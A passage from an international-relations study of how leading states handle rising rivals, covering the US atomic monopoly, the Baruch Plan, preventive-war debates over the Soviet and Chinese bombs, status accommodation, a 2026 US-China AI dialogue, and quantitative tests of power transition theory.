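American officials agreed that their atomic monopoly couldn't last but disagreed about when it would end. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised wartime science, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in three or four years. According to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, the experts who advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had no doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without American help in four to twenty years. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and successor, concluded that the end of the monopoly should guide American policy whatever the exact date.

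Stimson changed his mind about sharing in the summer of 1945. In July he advised President Truman to consider whether sharing could be safe before the Soviet government put its promised constitution into effect, and to explore how the American head start might help bring about that change. In September he wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) that demanding such change would cause resentment and make it less likely.

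Stimson now argued that the date of the first Soviet bomb mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union would by then be a willing partner. He thought that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust and speed up the Soviet programme. He proposed that the United States, with British backing, directly offer the Soviet Union a deal. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would impound its existing bombs if all three agreed never to use one without the others' consent. Stimson wanted to keep other countries out at first because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take seriously a proposal from a large conference of small states.

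The sharing Stimson proposed was mainly joint control of the bomb. Patterson noted that Stimson did not propose to reveal how to make it. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner, but he thought that risk was smaller than the risk of embittering them.

Stimson's case for sharing depended almost entirely on whether it would change the rival's behaviour, because the United States would lose little by giving up a short lead. As a rough calculation, suppose the United States gains 1 unit of benefit from a year of monopoly and would lose 20 from a lasting arms race. If sharing ends the monopoly a year early, it is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of the arms race by more than 5 percentage points. Stimson offered little evidence that sharing would have this effect, beyond his experience that the way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him.

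The cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, his last day in office. According to the US Department of Energy's history on its OSTI site, the cabinet was unenthusiastic and the discussion shifted to sharing information. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, considered the bomb "the property of the American people". Polls that month found that about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen surveyed opposed sharing atomic secrets. Truman told Stimson that he agreed with his approach but never fully committed to it.

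### The plan for an international authority

The idea of joint control survived in a different form. In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study it. The committee's board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's nuclear raw materials, plants and stockpiles. The plants would be spread among countries. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize one, which would give other countries a clear warning and time to respond.

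The consultants acknowledged that any plan for international control would probably speed up the end of the American atomic monopoly, which they expected to disappear within five to twenty years anyway. The United States would disclose information in stages, leaving the construction of the bomb itself until last. In the letter accompanying the consultants' work in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as one year for a country capable of building a bomb in five, but no appreciable time for a country whose programme was spread over a much longer period. The United States could continue to make bombs when the international authority began work.

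The consultants pointed out that these provisions would leave the United States in a favourable position if the plan failed at any point, because bomb-making facilities would remain on American soil throughout the transition. The Soviet Union had reason to dislike this arrangement. The authority would first have to control uranium supplies, which required surveys and access to other countries' territory, so the Soviets would have had to open their territory while the Americans still had the only bombs.

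Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. According to the Department of Energy's OSTI account, he insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had avoided the veto question. Under Baruch's terms, as recorded in the Australian foreign minister's telegram *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, bomb production would stop only once a system of controls and punishments was operating effectively.

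Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He also rejected any change to the veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets maintained that they couldn't negotiate fairly while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the US Navy tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

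The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Whichever side moved first would have to trust the other to follow, the Soviets by accepting inspection or the Americans by giving up their bombs. Neither side offered a sequence that left both equally exposed at each stage.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. Baruch's additions were partly to blame, since the veto clause gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse. But Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin would not have accepted any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in the American advantage, and adds that Truman and Baruch would not compromise either. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav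 Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. So the plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's additions. Truman never made the private offer that Stimson had wanted to make a year earlier, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered it.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just under four years after Stimson's memorandum and slightly sooner than his experts' shortest estimate. Spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed its design to Moscow. The secrets Congress wanted to protect had therefore already leaked.

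### The United States considers preventive war, 1945–54

Some Americans wanted to use the lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that it didn't fully trust.

The American nuclear monopoly was less useful against the Soviet Union than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the air force's plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile overrun much of Western Europe.

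After the Soviet atomic test, American planners began to estimate when the Soviets could do serious damage to the United States. NSC 68, a secret strategy review completed in April 1950, put the date at 1954, when it projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs. It considered preventive war but advised against it, arguing that an American attack would probably not force the Soviet government to give in and that most Americans would find it morally repugnant. It recommended a large military build-up instead.

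American officials continued to raise the idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. In August 1950, during the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the air force suspended the head of its Air War College for talking to a reporter about destroying Soviet atomic sites. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, raised the possibility of provoking a war before the Soviets had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this violated American principles. At the end of 1954, despite his private worries about the cost of deterrence, President Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war and acts intended to provoke one.

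The two countries did not go to war when the lead ended, but they entered an arms race of the kind Stimson had predicted. The US government spent heavily to stay ahead, restricted trade with the Soviet bloc and built up its alliances, a course earlier sections called holding. Walker treats measures like these as milder forms of prevention, on a scale that runs from doing nothing to war. By his account, the US government rejected preventive war but still practised prevention in a milder form.

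### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb, 1961–64

The United States had an enormous nuclear lead over China, which had no bomb and no means of reaching American territory. But President Kennedy feared what would follow a Chinese nuclear test. One adviser recalled him saying the test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the administration's debate over how to respond, using declassified documents.

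American intelligence kept changing its forecast of China's first nuclear test. At the end of 1960 analysts thought it would most probably come in 1963, and in April 1962 they thought it would probably come later, perhaps by several years. In July 1963 they guessed early 1964 at the soonest. In late August 1964 they said it would not happen before the end of that year. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

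American intelligence analysts' main mistake was to assume that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, as the other nuclear powers had, when it was enriching uranium. They misidentified a fuel plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor. They also thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from complete when it was only months away from producing enough uranium for a weapon.

The government considered several responses. George McGhee, a senior State Department planner, proposed encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did. The aim was to reduce China's prestige by sharing with a third country. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, vetoed even an exploratory step. The Joint Chiefs listed military options including blockades, sabotage, invasion by the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan, and air strikes, one of them with a tactical nuclear weapon. When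 the Nationalist leader's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed a commando raid in September 1963, Kennedy asked whether Chinese defences wouldn't shoot down the aircraft carrying the men.

Kennedy preferred to work with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to explore whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. He had also been willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked. Khrushchev wasn't interested, because the Soviets still hoped to repair relations with China and he couldn't be seen plotting against another communist country. Soviet cooperation mattered because the Joint Chiefs thought it might determine whether China escalated or quickly gave way.

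The most thorough analysis came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons couldn't reach America, so he expected China to use its bomb to deter attacks and gain prestige. In April 1964 he studied how the United States might strike:

- An American air raid would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely.
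- The Nationalists couldn't carry out an air raid without help that the United States would be unable to hide.
- A ground attack would need agents inside China, and the United States had none available.
- A team of 100 Nationalist commandos could do great damage but not destroy a whole plant.

Even a successful attack would delay China by only four or five years. China would start again, probably underground and with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not have found all the sites. American analysts had misidentified the plant at Baotou, which Johnson thought a commando team could conceivably destroy.

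Some officials disagreed with Robert Johnson's conclusions. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, thought the State Department was playing down the political consequences. After the test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that Robert Johnson had underrated how far a strike would discourage other countries from building bombs.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The advisers left open the options of attacking if wider hostilities broke out and of approaching Moscow again. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either of their countries. Johnson also wanted to avoid a wider war over Vietnam and was campaigning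 as the peace candidate in an election a few weeks away.

The test caused less alarm than Kennedy had expected, except on Taiwan. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not use them as cover to attack its neighbours. Burr and Richelson think that a strike would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, and that the test may have hastened the improvement in relations with China under President Nixon. Their judgement is reasonable, but Rathjens's worry wasn't foolish. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device of its own in 1974.

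### What went with sharing

| | Common enemy | Friendly riser | Lead thought temporary | Leader able to exploit the lead alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–22 | no | yes | yes | no, too expensive | parity by treaty |
| Magnetron, 1940 | largely, though the US was neutral | yes | yes | no, too few factories | gift |
| Bomb and the Soviet Union, 1945–54 | not after 1945 | no | yes | yes | failed offer of joint control, then no attack |
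| Bomb and China, 1961–64 | no | no | yes | yes | no attack |

The most common argument for giving away a lead is that it can't last, and Stimson made it. But leaders believed this in all four cases, including the two in which they kept the lead as long as they could, so the belief alone can't explain why some of them made concessions. It does give a state less to lose by sharing. Acheson estimated that the first disclosures would shorten the American lead by a year at most, but the American government was still unwilling to give up that much without guarantees.

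A common enemy helps explain why Britain gave the United States the magnetron in 1940, because every radar set the Americans built might be used against Germany. There was no such enemy in 1921. The United States and the Soviet Union had been allies against Hitler, but this did little to help Stimson's proposal a few weeks after the war ended.

Friendship could explain both of Britain's decisions, but the rising power was the United States each time, so we can't separate the effect of friendship from those of a shared language, shared institutions or British dependence on American money. Britain also couldn't have used either lead on its own. It couldn't afford to win a naval race in 1921 and couldn't produce enough radar sets in 1940, whereas the United States could build bombs without help in 1945. A leader may be much more willing to share when it needs the other country to get any value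 from its lead.

None of the four leaders shared a capability with a country it regarded as its main rival. The Washington treaty was a bargain over fleet sizes, and the Americans who received the magnetron were potential allies. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have shared both control and knowledge with a rival, but the two governments never agreed on who would go first.

### What went with restraint from attack

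The risks of attacking weighed heavily in both American debates. A war with the Soviet Union would probably have meant losing Western Europe at the start, and a raid on China might have led to attacks on Taiwan or a larger war in Asia. Planners also doubted that force would solve the problem, because bombing would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would delay China's nuclear program by only a few years. The bargaining models imply that a temporary gain can justify an attack only when the expected losses are small.

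Poor intelligence gave Robert Johnson one of his best arguments against a strike, since the United States couldn't be sure of hitting every target. But Kennedy was drawn to the idea in 1963, when his government knew even less. Poor intelligence may also have made it easier to put off a decision by making the Chinese test look further away than it was.

In the Chinese case, the documents suggest that officials' expectations of China's behavior also mattered a great deal. When Robert Johnson's study circulated in late 1963, Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy that there was less incentive to attack if China was going to remain cautious. Komer was in effect lowering his estimate of the probability of a future war, which is one of Levy's four conditions for a strong preventive motive. A strike became less attractive because officials came to believe that they could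 tolerate a nuclear-armed China.

Moral and political objections also appear in both debates, though leaders who reject a war on practical grounds have good reason to cite principle too. Ridgway, a general, made his objection privately while arguing against other planners, so it is more believable than a public speech.

### What four chosen cases cannot prove

The leader did not attack in any of these cases, but that result depends on which cases were chosen. Including Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and Israel in 1981 would have changed it. Both leaders were also democracies, so the cases can't test Schweller's claim that authoritarian states are the ones that start preventive wars.

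Only two of the four cases involved serious talk of an attack, which is a very small sample. If leaders who considered preventive war went ahead one time in four, two such debates would both end peacefully 56 per cent of the time. The two debates weren't independent either. The American officials who discussed China in 1963 had lived with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for 14 years, which probably made a Chinese bomb seem easier to tolerate.

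The outcomes can't show whether the decisions were right. Peace after 1964 doesn't prove that restraint was safe, because a dangerous gamble can still turn out well. The failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't prove that Stimson was wrong in 1945 either. He wanted to make the Soviets a private offer before distrust hardened, but they received a public plan nine months later, with Baruch's conditions attached.

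## Can a leader offer status instead of material capabilities?

A leader that refuses to give its main rival any material capabilities can still offer it recognition, a higher rank or a say in decisions. Scholars call this status accommodation. In the strait example, A would keep its warship designs to itself but make B's admiral co-chair of the commission that writes the shipping rules.

### Why a rising state wants rank

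In *Status in World Politics* (2014), Deborah Larson, T. V. Paul and William Wohlforth define status as collective beliefs about where a state ranks on things people value, such as wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic influence. B can build a navy by itself, but its status as a naval power depends on recognition by other states.

Status is appealing partly because other governments consult a recognised great power before they decide things, and smaller states give way to it without waiting for a threat. Gilpin thought of prestige in roughly this way, as a reputation for power that saves a state from having to use it. Status theorists add that leaders and citizens also want rank for its own sake and will give up other things to get it. Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) compares states' capabilities with the diplomatic recognition they receive and finds that those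 with less recognition than their power would suggest are more likely to start conflicts. Diplomatic recognition is a crude measure of status, because a state may host few embassies for reasons that also make it prone to war.

If B values rank for its own sake, A may be able to offer B status that benefits B more than it hurts A. In the two-period bargaining example, A chose war, which was worth 1.55 to it, because B would accept no less than 0.55 of the later tolls. Suppose B values A's recognition of it as an equal at 0.15, and would forfeit that recognition by fighting. B would then accept 0.4 of the tolls plus the recognition. A would keep 0.6, so peace would be worth 1.6 to it before counting any loss from recognising B. A would no longer attack as long as that loss was less than 0.05.

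The deal fails if B can gain the same recognition by winning a war. Fighting later would then be worth 0.64 to B, so A could keep only 0.51 of the later tolls and would again do better by fighting now. Victories have often raised a country's rank. After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Britain raised its legation in Tokyo to an embassy, a rank that great powers then reserved mostly for one another.

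### Joining the club, beating it or finding another game

In *Status Seekers* (2010) and *Quest for Status* (2019), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko describe three ways for a state to raise its rank. They take the three from social identity theory, the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner's work on how groups react to low standing.

A state that chooses mobility adopts the values and practices of the leading states to join them, as West Germany and Japan did after 1945. A state that chooses competition tries to surpass the leader in whatever gives the leader its rank, usually military power or spheres of influence, as Khrushchev's Soviet Union did with missiles. A state that chooses creativity finds a different scale on which it already ranks high, or presents a supposed weakness as a strength. Larson and Shevchenko give the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried in the late 1980s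 to make the Soviet Union a leader in new ideas about security when it could no longer keep up economically.

A rising state's strategy depends partly on whether the leading states admit newcomers. If they do, it has reason to imitate them. If they don't, it will probably compete when the ranking looks unfair or unstable, and turn to creativity when the ranking looks fair or secure. A leader's decline makes the ranking look unstable, so refusing to admit a rising state may lead to an arms race, even if the same refusal led to creativity when the leader was far ahead.

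Steven Ward argued in *Lost in Translation* (2017) that this account misreads the psychology it draws on. In the original theory, mobility means an individual leaving a low-ranked group for a better one, whereas a whole state has no group to leave. The three strategies may still describe foreign policy well, but Tajfel and Turner's experiments support them less than it seems.

In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Ward argues that when other states repeatedly rebuff a rising state's claims to higher rank, people at home conclude that the existing order will never satisfy them. Politicians who favour patience cannot point to any gains, and they lose ground to rivals who want to reject the order. Ward therefore expects a thwarted state to attack the order's rules and institutions as well as demand territory.

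Japan is one of his cases. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations covenant. A majority of the commission voted for it, but President Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it needed unanimity. Japan did get Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong, so it gained materially but was denied the symbolic recognition it wanted. In 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League. But Japan cooperated with the Western powers through most of the 1920s. The break came after the Depression and the army's seizure of Manchuria, so the insults can't explain its timing.

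### What a leader can grant

*Accommodating Rising Powers* (2016), edited by T. V. Paul, treats accommodation as ranging from symbolic gestures to a full share in running the system. It includes membership and privileges in institutions, a share in leadership, and acceptance of the rising power's sphere of influence. Some of these concessions require the leader to give up much more than others do.

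| Grant | Example | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Britain made its envoy in Washington an ambassador in 1893 | Almost nothing |
| Seat and votes | IMF members agreed in 2010 to raise China's voting share from about 4 to 6 per cent | Few votes, and the United States kept its veto |
| Joint rule-making | The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired disarmament talks from 1962 and drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together | Needing Soviet agreement to the text |
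| Sphere of responsibility | Britain let the United States build and control a Central American canal alone in 1901 | A naval position in the Caribbean |

The last two rows show how status can turn into power. A veto or a canal gives B power that a title does not, so a leader that wants to grant status without capability has to consider what else the honour gives B.

A leader can also lose the benefit of a small concession by delaying it. The US Congress did not approve the IMF reform until the end of 2015. By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain, Germany, France and Italy had joined it against American advice. China might have created the bank anyway, but the delay gave it a good argument for doing so.

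### Britain, the United States and Germany

Britain faced two rising powers at the end of the nineteenth century and accommodated only one. In 1895 the United States intervened in Britain's dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. Richard Olney, the secretary of state, wrote that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent" and that its "fiat" was law there. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, replied that the Monroe Doctrine, which opposed European expansion in the Americas, had no standing in international law. In December, President Cleveland asked Congress for a commission to draw the border and implied that he would enforce the result.

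Salisbury's government gave way early in 1896 and accepted arbitration. The tribunal had two British judges, two American judges and a Russian, but no Venezuelan. In 1899 it awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed land. Britain had conceded that the United States could intervene in such disputes, but kept most of the territory.

Britain then made larger concessions. An 1850 treaty barred either Britain or the United States from controlling a Central American canal alone. Britain agreed to change it in 1900, but rejected the Senate's amendments to the new text. The second Hay–Pauncefote Treaty, signed in November 1901, let the United States build and run the canal by itself and did not mention fortifying it, which Britain took as permission. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal about Alaska's border voted with the Americans against Canada, and the two Canadian judges refused to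 sign the award. The same year the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, publicly welcomed the Monroe Doctrine.

Germany also wanted status. Bernhard von Bülow, then foreign secretary, told parliament in 1897 that Germany demanded its "place in the sun". The naval law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and the law of 1900 raised the number to 38. In 1904 Britain and France settled Morocco's future without consulting Germany, though France had made separate deals with Italy and Spain. Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier in 1905 to protest, and Germany insisted on an international conference. At the conference in 1906, only Austria-Hungary firmly supported Germany.

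In 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin in a last serious attempt to reach an agreement. Britain wanted Germany to slow its naval building, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

### Did status make the difference?

Some evidence favours the status explanation. In the Venezuela dispute, Britain gave the Americans recognition and almost no land, and relations quickly improved. In 1911, after a second crisis over Morocco, France gave Germany a large part of the French Congo in return for a free hand in Morocco, but German nationalists denounced the deal as a humiliation. Michelle Murray, in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (2019), argues that the United States and Germany both built navies partly to win recognition as great powers, and that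 Britain treated the American navy as legitimate and the German navy as a threat.

But Germany had received honours, some of them from Britain. It had hosted the great powers' congress of 1878, and Queen Victoria had made Wilhelm an admiral of the British fleet in 1889. Britain also gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland in 1890, in exchange for German claims in East Africa, and dropped its own claims in Samoa in 1899.

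Material interest explains Britain's choice more simply. The German fleet was in the North Sea, within a day's sailing of the British coast, while the American fleet was across the Atlantic. Canada was almost impossible to defend. Lord Selborne, the head of the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could build a larger navy than Britain's whenever they chose to pay for it. Treistman (2017) argues more generally in *The Preemptive Paradox* that established great powers seldom try to stop a newcomer, because they worry more about existing rivals, which can hurt them at once. He notes that Britain and France let Prussia rise in the eighteenth century while they balanced against each other, and that Britain helped Japan modernise its economy and armed forces. The Japanese example also counts against the idea that Britain made room for the Americans only because they spoke English.

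The Haldane talks support the same conclusion. A neutrality promise would have left France and Russia to face Germany without British help, and no title or seat could have replaced that promise. Material interest probably decided which rival Britain was willing to accommodate, while status affected how the rival received the concessions. Nobody can separate these influences with much confidence, because there are only two main cases and they differ in geography, language and type of government.

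### Four objections

Jonathan Mercer, in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017), argues that leaders mistake their own pride for other people's respect. His main case is the South African War of 1899 to 1902, which Britain fought partly for prestige that, in his account, other governments did not grant. If he is right, chasing prestige is a waste. Granting it may still help, because a rising state that feels respected may behave better even if the respect is imaginary. But on Mercer's argument, A would probably get little gratitude, since B may feel equally proud without A's gift or decide that A only gave way to its strength.

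Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent argue in *The Status of Status in World Politics* (2021) that the usual definition of status hides contradictions between honour, which is about esteem, and standing, which is about position. A state could gain one and lose the other. Germany before 1914 had high standing and still felt slighted, so a scholar could describe it as satisfied or deprived depending on which meaning suited the argument. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying specific claims, such as a seat at a conference, and asking whether officials wanted them enough to give up something material.

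Rank may also be zero-sum, because only one state can be first and any gain for B is a loss for A. This applies less to membership of a club, and Britain could concede primacy in the Americas while keeping it at sea. William Wohlforth argued in 2009 that states compete most fiercely over rank when the hierarchy is ambiguous, as it is near parity. A can therefore concede rank more easily when B has 60 per cent of its power than when B has 95 per cent.

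The last objection, drawn from Copeland's theory, is that a satisfied rising state still grows and may not stay satisfied. The United States, for example, completely replaced Britain as the leading power, and in 1956 it used financial pressure to force Britain out of the Suez war. Granting the United States status did not prevent Britain's decline, but refusing it would not have slowed American growth either, and Britain avoided a war it would probably have lost. The objection is stronger against concessions that also transfer power, as Britain's acceptance of American control of the Panama Canal did.

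### The American–Chinese dialogue on AI

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in 2026 that gives China a kind of status without much access to American technology. They had met about AI in Geneva in 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, during a September round of talks in the United States. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

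When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred word for AI, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts otherwise match closely, and in both the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and another meeting in or by November. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use the term. The disagreement is small and didn't stop the talks, but it shows that each government wanted to describe a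 joint venture to its own public in its own words.

This arrangement offers China more status than material capability. In a November speech, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of two nations reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be sharing on a small scale. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the American technological lead, and the experts VOA interviewed expected the two countries to exchange incident reports rather than cooperate on technology. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need rules making its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened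 its limits on China's access to advanced chips, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

After that meeting Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He presented this as a major achievement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. It also notes a narrower understanding on nuclear weapons between Xi and President Biden in 2024. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

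United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from exchanging views towards making rules together, which would grant China much more status and be harder for the American government to offer. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

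### China's own organisation

China has meanwhile set up a body that it can lead without American permission. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to safe, fair and beneficial AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

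In Larson and Shevchenko's terms, this looks mostly like creativity. The United States claims first place in technology, while China claims it in openness and help for poorer countries. Xi said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", which The Daily Jagran contrasts with Trump's claim to lead. It also involves some competition, because the organisation could eventually write technical standards that rival American ones.

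The World AI Cooperation Organization's membership limits what China has gained from it so far. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan among the members, but not India or any G7 or European Union country. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank attracted many more American allies at its founding, perhaps because it had money to lend and contracts to award.

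The two forums give China different kinds of status. The bilateral dialogue places it beside the United States, but the American government can end the talks at any time. The Shanghai organisation brings recognition mainly from poorer and weaker countries, and China would keep that recognition even if its relations with the United States broke down.

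## How well do the theories fit the historical record?

Germany in 1914 fits Copeland's theory and Britain's retreat before the United States fits Organski's, so individual cases can't decide between them. Since 1980 political scientists have also compiled lists of wars and of occasions when one state caught up with another, and checked whether the two coincide.

### The first count

Organski and Kugler ran the first test in *The War Ledger*. They studied pairs of contenders, the few states strong enough to compete for first place, from 1860 to 1975. They measured power by national output and counted each pair in each span of about two decades as one observation.

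| Power of the two contenders | Observations | With war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

Contenders fought only when one was overtaking the other, though half of the overtakings were peaceful. If overtaking had nothing to do with war, the chance that all five wars would occur during overtakings would be about 1.6 per cent.

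That figure is correct only if the five observations were separate events, and they weren't. The book's four great wars were the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars, so at least two of the observations came from the same war. If there were only two independent events, the chance of getting this result by luck would be 24 per cent.

Organski and Kugler concluded that contenders don't fight without a power transition. Steve Chan disputed this in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), listing great-power wars that broke out without one. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues debated the book with him in *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), where Jack Levy, one of the reviewers, agreed that the claim was wrong. Levy also shared Chan's doubts about including the wars of 1870 and 1904, since none of the states in them was trying to challenge Britain or the global order.

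Levy thinks the theory also misreads the two remaining cases, the world wars, by treating them as a contest between Britain and Germany for world supremacy. The Anglo-German naval race was basically over by 1912, and, like Copeland, he thinks German leaders in 1914 mainly feared Russia. He would instead start from the balance of armies and alliances in Europe.

### Other samples and other measures

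Later researchers tried to get around the shortage of cases. In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama studied all great powers instead of only contenders, and replaced national output with a composite index of capabilities. They still found that transitions helped predict war.

Woosang Kim's *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992) covers 1648 to 1815 and adds the expected support of allies to each state's own power. Kim found that war was more likely when the two sides' combined power was about equal. Chan doesn't accept this as a test of Organski's theory, which was about domestic growth in the industrial age. Kim's result is arguably better evidence for a different claim, that evenly matched coalitions are dangerous.

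In 1997, Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park tested whether the original finding held under a different measure of power. They compared newer GDP estimates with the Correlates of War index, which combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Support for the theory depended on which measure they used.

The choice of power measure affects how researchers classify the present. Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition theory in DiCicco and colleagues, points out that the Correlates of War index has China passing the United States in the late 1990s. Some power transition researchers, using GDP adjusted for differences in prices, had projected that China would be ahead by 2020, which Rhamey says most observers would find dubious. A researcher could therefore record either a peaceful transition a quarter of a century ago or no transition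 yet. Rhamey proposes adjusting output for political capacity, the measure Organski's school developed. That may be a better measure of power, but it also gives the researcher another choice to make.

### Testing for satisfaction

Organski expected war from a challenger that was both strong enough and dissatisfied. Most tests have looked only at strength.

Testing the theory on power alone can hide the effect it predicts. If war followed six of ten transitions with a dissatisfied challenger and none of ten others, a test that ignored satisfaction would give a risk of 30 per cent for all 20, although the true rates were 60 per cent and zero. Chan goes further and regards results based on power alone as suspect evidence for the theory, because it is about power and dissatisfaction in combination.

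Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tried to include both conditions in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996). They studied great powers and rivals within South America, and treated an unusually rapid military build-up as a sign that a state was committed to changing the order. War was more likely when parity and a build-up coincided. But states can also build up their militaries out of fear, so the measure may only reflect preparation for war.

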